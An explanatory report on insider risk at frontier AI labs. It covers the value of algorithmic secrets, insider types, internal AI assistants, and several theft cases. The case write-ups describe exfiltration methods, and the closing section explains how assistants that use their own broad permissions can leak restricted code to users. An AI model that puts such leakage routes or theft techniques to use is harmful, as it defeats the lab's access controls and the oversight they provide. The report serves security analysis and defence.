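# Insider Risk at Frontier AI Labs When Internal AI Tools Can Find and Condense Algorithmic Secrets

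## What frontier labs protect, and from whom

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other technology companies, they hold trade secrets, so they face insider risk, the possibility that someone with legitimate access takes, leaks or loses something the company wants to protect. Since about 2025, their staff have handed more and more questions and tasks to internal assistants, which are AI systems that employees use to search, explain, write or run things inside the company. An engineer who wanted to know how another team had stabilized a training run used to have to find and read the right code, or find the right colleague and ask. An assistant can now fetch the material and explain it in a page.

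That page would help a thief as much as it helps an honest engineer. The harm it could do depends on what secrets the lab holds, how a rival could use them, and who inside the company might steal them.

### Weights and insights

A lab trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and they are stored in a large file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

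The lab also knows how to produce such a file. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, calls this kind of knowledge algorithmic insight. Its July 2026 report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) defines the term as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes weights, raw datasets, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public. An insight that a lab keeps unpublished is an algorithmic secret.

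RAND sorts insights into three classes. The best illustrations are techniques that labs once had to themselves and later published.

The 2022 "Chinchilla" result is an example from training of a finding that fits in a sentence. A lab with a fixed computing budget can use it for a bigger model or for more training text. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that the same budget could produce a better model with fewer parameters and more data.

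Post-training is what a lab does to a model after the main training run. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the lab trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and the lab then tunes the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. RLHF did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, and it costs little compared with a full training run.

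Inference means running a finished model, and speculative decoding is a way to speed it up. A small, fast model drafts the next few words, and the large model checks the whole draft at once instead of producing each word in turn. In some settings, this gives users faster answers and lets the lab handle more requests on the same chips.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no further research, but only that model. A stolen algorithmic insight doesn't include a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. A thief who studies stolen weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

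### Two terabytes and two pages

The two assets differ most plainly in size. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and would take about 185 days to send over a link that carries 1 megabit per second. A two-page training recipe is about 5 kilobytes of plain text and would take 0.04 seconds over the same link.

A lot depends on the assumption that the link is slow. An ordinary gigabit line would carry the weights out in about four and a half hours, so their size protects them only if the lab keeps them on a small number of servers and limits how fast data can leave. A lab can do both, but it has no comparable way to limit how fast the recipe gets out, because an employee can read it and remember it.

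Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties, including its size. They link four of the properties to how easily the insight leaks, and the other two to how much an adversary would want it.

| Property | Question | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and complexity | Could one person memorize it, or does it run to thousands of lines of code? | Leakage |
| Access | How many employees need it to do their jobs? | Leakage |
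| Medium and location | Is it in code, documents, slides, chat messages or people's heads? | Leakage |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from how the product behaves? | Leakage |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | Value |
| Shelf life | How long before the field overtakes it or someone else discovers it? | Value |

Algorithmic secrets vary in observability. Outsiders quickly noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. Secrets are also hard to classify by medium, because one insight usually exists in several. A training recipe can exist as code, as an internal write-up and in the memories of a dozen people, and a thief needs only one of these.

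RAND found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in its expert workshop observed that the core of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

How large a secret is and who can access it also depend on the tools people have. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to smuggle out and harder to memorize. The reasons it works might fit on two pages, but until recently someone who understood the pipeline had to write those pages.

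### What the labs themselves treat as secret

Labs do not publish lists of their secrets, but their redactions give some idea of what they protect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of October 2026 assessing how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, with a high level of access. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

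Single numbers can be sensitive too. Labs usually keep secret how much computation they use to train a model, for competitive reasons, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in remarks reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. He also acknowledged that releasing Anthropic's own figures would have a downside for the company. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later tuning, is also sensitive. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that labs rarely share such data.

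A rival could use these numbers to judge how far ahead a competitor is, and perhaps which line of research is paying off, but it couldn't build anything from them. An employee can learn this sort of thing by asking an internal assistant for a summary of recent results, without seeing any secret code.

### What a secret is worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in effective compute. A new method that lets a lab reach the same result with half the computation is equivalent to doubling the lab's hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the savings come from better data as well as better algorithms. This matters little here, because RAND counts methods of cleaning and selecting data as insights.

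The older estimate, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, was that the computation needed to reach a given level of prediction accuracy fell by about a factor of three each year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites this estimate. RAND uses the same figure and traces it to language models from 2012 to 2023, when the computation required halved roughly every eight months.

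A newer estimate is twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests, then separates gains due to more computation from gains due to better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary for general readers, the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Some of the gap between three and six probably arises because the older study measured raw text prediction, while the newer one used test scores, which also rise when a lab improves its post-training.

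A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher rate, about sixtyfold a year, for developers catching up to a level someone else has already reached. One commenter objected that the result relied on a few models, particularly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers were widely thought to have used brute computation to compensate for inefficient methods. Starting from an inefficient model makes whatever comes next look like a huge improvement. The objection seems right for measuring progress at the frontier of efficiency, and sixfold is the better figure for valuing a leading lab's secrets.

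The most recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote on December 4, 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation involved, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, much of the company's competitive position depends on what its employees know.

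These rates allow a rough estimate of what a lead is worth in dollars. If methods improve sixfold a year and one lab is nine months ahead of another, the follower needs about 3.8 times as much compute (6 raised to the power 9/12) to match the leader's model. If the leader used 10²⁶ operations, the follower would need about 3.8 × 10²⁶. If the leader's training run cost $100 million, the follower's would cost about $380 million, assuming it could get the chips. Under the older threefold rate, the multiplier would be about 2.3.

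The calculation values all nine months of work, but a thief will seldom get all of it. If the 3.8x gain came from ten independent techniques of equal strength, each would be worth about 14%, because ten 14% gains multiply to about 3.8x. Real techniques are unequal, and a few are worth far more than that. But when an advantage is spread over many modest improvements, a thief who takes one of them gains little, while a tool that can gather all ten into one answer makes a much larger theft possible.

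The sixfold rate also describes the whole field, including published methods, so it does not measure how long a particular lead lasts. Experts dispute whether labs can keep secrets long enough for the protection to matter.

### What a thief still needs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training method is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Anyone else has to sell it or pass it on.

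The need for chips is greater than it first appears because many methods help only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that do little or even some harm in small training runs but become more valuable as the runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one set of experiments in which replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times as much computation in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷. Extrapolated to the scale at which Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, the gain is about 91 times. Similarly, the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ operations compared with the earlier rule, but it reduces the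 computation needed by a factor of ten or more at the scale of frontier models.

A thief with a few hundred chips might test a stolen technique, see no improvement and discard it. The buyer who gains most is a rival lab, or a state that has large data centers but lags in methods.

Labs also protect their knowledge of what failed. A finished recipe records the choices that worked but not the experiments that ruled out the alternatives, so engineers who adapt it to different chips or data may have to rediscover those dead ends. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, it said that the sum excluded earlier research and trial experiments. RAND cites outside analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware served many purposes, so the difference doesn't measure the cost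 of failed experiments alone, but it does show that the final run accounts for only a small part of a model's cost. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the computation used to develop each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the amount required doubled every year, so stealing them spares a thief more and more computation.

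Records of failure tend to be scattered across abandoned code branches, old chat threads and half-finished notebooks, and few people would have the patience to search through them by hand.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems or premises, including employees, contractors, and visiting auditors. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. There are good reasons for doing this, but it increases the number of people who could leak secrets.

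Employees can misuse access they legitimately hold. In RAND's terms, an employee who gives a competitor a document they are allowed to read has still acquired it for that competitor without authorization. Employees come to do this in different ways, which call for different defenses.

A disloyal insider acts for his own reasons and does not need an outsider to approach him first. He may want money or a better job at a rival, hold a grudge, or think the technology should be public.

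An intelligence service or a competitor recruits an insider by finding an employee who is open to persuasion and offering him money, flattery or a cause. A planted insider already works for the outside party when he applies for the job. A capable state can spend years training a candidate to be a strong applicant for a sensitive post, and he may have an excellent record and no visible grievance. RAND considers planting an insider costly for the adversary and highly effective.

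A coerced insider does not want to help the adversary. The adversary may threaten the insider or their relatives, or create leverage over the insider. In one familiar pattern, the adversary asks for a small, seemingly harmless favor, later explains that it was a crime, and demands more in exchange for silence. Background checks at hiring cannot catch this because the compromising act has not happened yet.

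Careless insiders intend no harm, but they describe their work too freely at a conference, leave a document on a personal laptop, or answer a friendly stranger's well-prepared questions. RAND's experts ranked human intelligence as the top threat, and much of their concern was about accidental disclosure of this kind.

The last group is people who have left. A former researcher no longer has an account, but she keeps what she remembers, including anything she learned from an assistant in her last months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that she may not recognize which parts of what she knows belong to her old employer.

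An outsider with a stolen account is not an insider, although the two are easy to confuse in practice. A hacker who has tricked an engineer out of her password has no legitimate access, but he looks like the engineer to the systems he enters, and an internal assistant will answer him as it would answer her. Stronger login checks and company-managed devices can keep out an impostor, but they do nothing about the real engineer if she turns against the lab. An impostor also usually knows less than she does. He may not know what the project is called or where the results are kept. Before assistants arrived, that ignorance slowed him down and exposed him to detection. Being able to ask an assistant questions in ordinary language removes part of that handicap.

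RAND ranks attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the strongest states, and puts insiders at the middle level with criminal syndicates. That level fits an insider acting alone, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with a state's money and patience.

### What internal assistants do now

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its internal use of AI, and its essay *When AI builds itself* describes how that use has changed. Up to 2023, staff wrote code and documents on laptops. They then used chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files, and current agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

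By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share passed 90% in September, according to a stock-market filing summarized in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 金融界. The filing also reported that each engineer's daily code contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The essay had given a figure of 8 times for the second quarter and warned that lines of code overstate real productivity, which applies even more to the larger figure. But the volume itself matters for security, because people are less and less likely to have read the code their own company runs on.

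Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) states that more than 90% of the measured tasks were at or above a level Anthropic calls "AI collaboration". In November, AP (2026) reported that an independent analysis had found Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. A lab that severely restricted its assistants would give up some of that speed, which is the main reason the question of access is hard.

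The assistants need to see so much because the files a task requires can't always be known in advance. In one incident from the essay, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting after another, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours; a person would have needed two or three days. An assistant confined to the engineer's own project might well have missed the cause.

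Code review is another case. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. A reviewer has to read a good deal of the system's other code to understand how a change affects it.

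The work also leaves records. To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had been working on problems such as why a training run kept crashing, and it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The company evidently keeps records of at least some of these sessions. Such records contain the reasoning, including false starts, that a finished recipe omits, so they belong on any list of places where algorithmic secrets are stored.

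One Anthropic employee in the essay also describes a social change, with some regret. Work used to run on small favors between colleagues, and each favor created "a little mutual awareness." Asking Claude is faster and creates no obligation. But relying on colleagues also served as a security control, though labs never designed it as one, because a colleague who gets an odd question may wonder why the person is asking, or answer only the part that seems necessary.

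### How access is decided

An assistant built on a general model has no information about a company's private files until something supplies it. Retrieval means fetching company documents or code for the assistant to base its answer on. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages ahead of time and stores them in an index arranged by meaning. When an employee asks a question, the system finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. Coding agents often search and open files directly instead of using an index. Both approaches need a rule for which files the assistant can retrieve.

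Companies mostly write access rules in one of two ways. Role-based access control ties permissions to a job, so that every "pretraining engineer" can open the pretraining code. It is simple to run, but it tends to give people more access than they need, because a role has to cover everything that anyone in it might need. Attribute-based access control checks several facts about each request, such as the person's team, the sensitivity of the file, the device and the time. It can express a rule like "members of this project, on a company laptop, until the project ends," but someone has to keep all those facts accurate.

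The technical rule rests on a judgment about who should know what. The strictest common principle is need-to-know, under which a person gets information only if a current task requires it. RAND illustrates it with an invented researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of text. The team that owns the recipe sends her a summary of that relationship but not the recipe itself, because she can do her job without it.

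A compartment formalizes that judgment. It is a defined body of information with its own list of authorized people, and anyone not on the list is denied access, however senior. Clearance applies to the person. A government, or the lab itself, grants it after looking into someone's background and deciding to trust them with information up to a certain level. Even a researcher with the highest clearance in the company would still need a task that required the recipe and a place on the list for the compartment that holds it.

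## Documented cases of insider theft and spying

Few cases of insiders taking secrets from AI developers have become public. Of those described here, only one has led to a conviction, and another has led to federal charges against an engineer who has not yet stood trial. The rest are companies' claims in civil lawsuits and one set of warnings that former staff described to reporters.

### The recording device at OpenAI

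Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported that his online profiles described him as an engineering lead on the company's "Agents Platform", and that he had earlier spent five years at Meta. His job gave him access to OpenAI's San Francisco offices but, according to the criminal complaint, not to one executive conference room or the meetings held there.

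Alfozan allegedly wanted to record those meetings. The US Department of Justice, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), said that executives often used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Prosecutors allege that on about September 28, 2026, he plugged an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, into a USB port on the back of the room's television. OpenAI told Forlini that the device had advanced encryption and transferred data in a way meant to evade monitoring.

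An OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for bugs found the recorder on September 30. The room had no camera at the time, but ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September. The company then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him going in and looking behind the television, where the recorder had been. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag in a different room, and security staff found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder inside. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions the October 5 footage as showing him planting the device, but by the Justice Department's dates he had planted it a week earlier.

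OpenAI reported the find to the FBI, whose agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. The company fired him the same day, having coordinated the timing with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation. Before the arrest, it had suspended his network access, taken back his equipment and put him on leave. OpenAI said it had used its own models "to understand the device and where it had come from" and to identify the employee responsible. The spokesperson gave no detail on what the models contributed, and camera footage and building records might have been enough to identify him.

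Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used AI tools himself. They say that between September 24 and 30 he used his spouse's account on an unnamed chatbot to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. They say he also put many questions to a "productivity tool", which Forlini presumed to be internal to OpenAI, asking for building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars, and for the locations of "leadership and exec" meetings and meetings with outside partners.

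*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes further allegations in a later court filing. According to the filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The tool may be the same product as the "productivity tool" in the complaint.

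If the allegations are true, Alfozan used the company's tool to find out where and when the people who knew the algorithmic secrets would be talking. None of these questions was a request for the secrets themselves. An employee could have an innocent reason to ask almost any one of them, but someone who asked an office manager all of them would probably have had to explain why.

The allegations have grown since October. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). They say dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and many of those covered possible trade secrets. At least one recording captured representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused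 of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which they say he had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

The device behind the television had been there for about two days when the sweep team found it, so it can't account for recordings made throughout the month. If prosecutors have dated the files correctly, most came from another recorder or from earlier visits that nobody noticed.

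On October 13 OpenAI said that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations don't necessarily contradict this, since a photographed file could be a slide or a memo. But the statement didn't cover algorithmic secrets that researchers explain aloud in a meeting, and a recording of the meeting would capture them.

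It is unclear who the recordings were for. Reuters reported that a member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact with Alfozan and wanted him to join a new AI business in the kingdom. Focal News quotes a May 2026 exchange in which a royal official told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he answered "100." Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A state might send such messages either to recruit a spy or to hire a talented engineer back home.

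Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first refused to release Alfozan, calling his flight risk "significant", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The next day they asked the court to take him back into custody, and the court set a hearing for December 3.

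The charge is much narrower than the headlines. Prosecutors have accused Alfozan, who is presumed innocent, of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime that carries at most five years in prison. To convict him, they don't have to prove that he took a trade secret or worked for a foreign state.

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices told the agency that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took those concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

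Their most specific complaint was about access to code. Most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone who could open it could see the technical details behind many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Companies use monorepos because they let engineers reuse each other's code and change several systems at once. But they also mean that an insider doesn't have to request access he can't justify.

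The five people said that OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a motivated person could find important information. Reuters noted that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be thieves in the past, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. The exposure can therefore grow even if the access rules stay the same.

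OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of the five people agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job".

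Both accounts could be accurate. A lab can restrict access to its training recipes and still leave many smaller improvements in code that most engineers can read. The lab might not class any one of these improvements as critical, but an insider with access to the code could collect several.

The story rests mostly on anonymous sources, some of whom have left and may not know the current controls, but OpenAI's own conduct partly supports it. According to one of the sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, before the sweep. A company satisfied with its defenses would be unlikely to do that while racing its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

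### Linwei Ding and Google

The only conviction is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on software for the data centers where Google trains and runs AI models, and his job gave him access to a wide range of technical documents about them. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and spring 2023.

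The pages Ding took covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a network card Google designed for the same purpose. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes computing hardware, and therefore much of what Ding took. The software that coordinates the chips comes closer to meeting the definition, because better coordination lets a lab train a larger model on the same chips in the same time.

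His method required no special skill. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to his own Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said that copying the text through Notes helped him avoid detection. Security software can recognize a protected file as it leaves the network, but a new PDF containing some of the same text is harder to recognize.

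During the uploads, a Chinese startup offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded an AI company in China. Google didn't know about the offer or the company. In December 2023, it noticed him uploading more files while he was in China, this time to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, signed a statement that he had deleted them, and resigned later that month.

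Google learned only afterward that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Its staff then reviewed his network activity records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about nineteen months before. Camera footage also showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a US office entrance, which made it look as if he were at work there.

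A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each carried up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for each theft count. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. The jury rejected this argument, but it should worry any company that gives employees open access to internal documents, because the law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

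### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024 and worked on training and developing Grok, the company's chatbot model. This put him much closer to algorithmic secrets than Ding had been.

According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to a personal system on July 25, 2025. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and was selling about $7 million of xAI stock. He resigned three days later. The company alleges that he renamed and compressed files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. It claims the material could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

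xAI says it found the transfer on August 11 in a routine review of logs from its data-protection software, 17 days after the copying. That is much faster than Google managed with Ding, but Li had already left. The company also says that he admitted taking files when he met its representatives with his lawyer present. If so, this would be strong evidence, although the account of the meeting comes from the party suing him.

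In September 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from any work on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its material. The emergency order did not decide whether he was liable. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away staff to obtain trade secrets. xAI also alleged that another departing engineer had used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, to move source code to a personal device. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the claims against OpenAI because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to refile them.

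That ruling shows how hard it is to trace a secret after an employee takes it. A company may be able to tell from its logs that a file reached his own computer, but not whether he later described its contents to a new colleague. The new employer may never ask where a good idea came from.

### OpenAI's claim about a returning Apple employee

Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in *Apple Inc. v. Liu*, and in October 2026 OpenAI told the court that it had found a theft from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) describes the filing, which concerns an unnamed employee who came to OpenAI from Apple, stayed for six months and went back.

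OpenAI alleges that he sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased hardware device to personal accounts. The files included images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, and information about suppliers. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, 2026, his last day at the company. Apple said on the day of the filing that, as of October 12, it had been unable to find any OpenAI confidential information. The court has made no findings on either statement.

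The files concern a consumer device rather than a way of training models, but the case is relevant because the transfer might never have been discovered without the lawsuit. OpenAI says it learned of the transfer through a forensic investigation that the lawsuit prompted, months after the employee had left.

### A comparison from chipmaking

Chip companies have guarded valuable processes for much longer than AI labs have. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has a reputation for strict controls. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three of its former employees over secrets from its 2-nanometer process, then its newest. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors said he persuaded former colleagues to share confidential files so that his new employer could improve its machines and win TSMC's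 business.

The colleagues could open the files as part of their jobs. According to prosecutors, they displayed the material on their work computers, and it was photographed by phone. Software that monitors uploads can't detect someone photographing a screen, but an employer can still notice when a person opens files he doesn't normally need. TSMC said its routine monitoring had picked up unusual activity.

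A photograph of a screen captures only what the screen shows, so a thief who photographs source code needs hundreds of pictures and then has to make sense of them. One picture would be enough to capture a one-page summary of the same code.

### The part AI tools played

| Case | Legal standing | What the accused took or allegedly took | Alleged or proven means | Discovery | Role of AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
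| Ding, Google | Convicted by a jury, January 2026 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputing software | Notes app, PDFs, personal cloud account | Later upload, then a search of old logs | None known |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged with intercepting communications; no verdict | Recordings of meetings; photographs of files | Hidden recorder; Dropbox; camera | Physical sweep | Alleged queries to a staff tool and a chatbot; AI-generated transcripts |
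| Li, xAI | Civil suit, filed August 2025 | Confidential files on xAI's technology | Copying to a personal system | Log review after 17 days | None known |
| Unnamed employee, OpenAI | Civil claim in a filing of October 2026 | Over 100 files on a hardware device | Transfer to personal accounts | Forensic work in another dispute | None known |

The Alfozan case is the only one of these four in which AI tools allegedly helped the accused. This count excludes OpenAI's use of its models to investigate the recorder. Prosecutors say a chatbot helped Alfozan with the equipment, a staff tool helped him choose rooms and meetings, and a transcription system turned hours of audio into text he could search.

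The transcripts may be the most telling detail. Recorded meetings are hard for a thief to use because someone has to listen to dozens of hours to find the few minutes that matter. Cheap transcription removes most of that work, and a general-purpose chatbot can then summarize the text. An insider who did this on his own computer would leave no record of it in the company's logs.

No public case yet involves an insider who asked a lab's internal assistant to find and explain a training method. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, partly because courts are slow. Ding began copying in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, and a jury convicted him three years and eight months later. If an insider misused an assistant in the spring of 2026 and the case moved at the same speed, the verdict would come around the end of 2029.

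### Thefts that leave no case

Detected cases are also unrepresentative of all thefts. All four accused in the table allegedly left something an investigator could find, such as a copied file, an upload record or a device behind a television. A researcher who reads two pages, remembers them and explains them to a new employer would leave no such evidence.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose insiders at AI labs commit twenty thefts, ten by copying files and ten by memory. If the labs detect half of the thefts by copying but only one in fifty of the thefts by memory, they will find on average 5 thefts by copying and 0.2 by memory. Copying would then account for about 96% of known thefts but only half of all thefts. Nobody knows the true detection rates, but the rate for memory must be far lower than the rate for copying.

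An assistant could raise or lower the numbers. Its logs may preserve an insider's questions word for word, which gives investigators more evidence once they suspect someone. In the Alfozan case, though, OpenAI's account starts with the physical sweep, and there is no public sign that his questions to the company's tool raised an alarm when he asked them. If he had asked about training methods instead of room calendars, and had never planted a recorder, his questions might have gone unread.

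Companies also decide which thefts the public hears about. Suing reveals the loss to customers and investors, and it may force the company to describe the secret to a court. A lab that discovers a leak can instead dismiss the employee quietly. In early 2023 an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employee discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. A company has the same reasons to stay silent about a theft by an employee.

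Investigators look hardest at people who have just resigned to join a rival or who have ties to a foreign government. Such people will therefore make up most of the known cases even if others steal just as often, so the nationalities in the table are not a reliable guide to who is dangerous. The table includes no coerced or careless insiders. Someone who accidentally reveals a secret has usually committed no crime and may not know they revealed it.

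## When the assistant can read more than its user

A lab that keeps a training recipe in a restricted repository relies on an access list to limit who reads it. The list works when people open the files themselves, but when an assistant reads the files for them, the list protects the recipe only if the software checks that the person asking is on it. Some assistants check their own account's permissions instead, and that account can usually open far more files than any one employee can.

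Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this problem, which they call "autocomplete and code assistant leakage", among 44 ways of stealing algorithmic insights. They say a coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase, or that the company has trained on it, may suggest code from repositories the user isn't allowed to open, even if the user isn't looking for it. For example, an engineer who types the first line of a function might get another team's unpublished method as the suggested completion.

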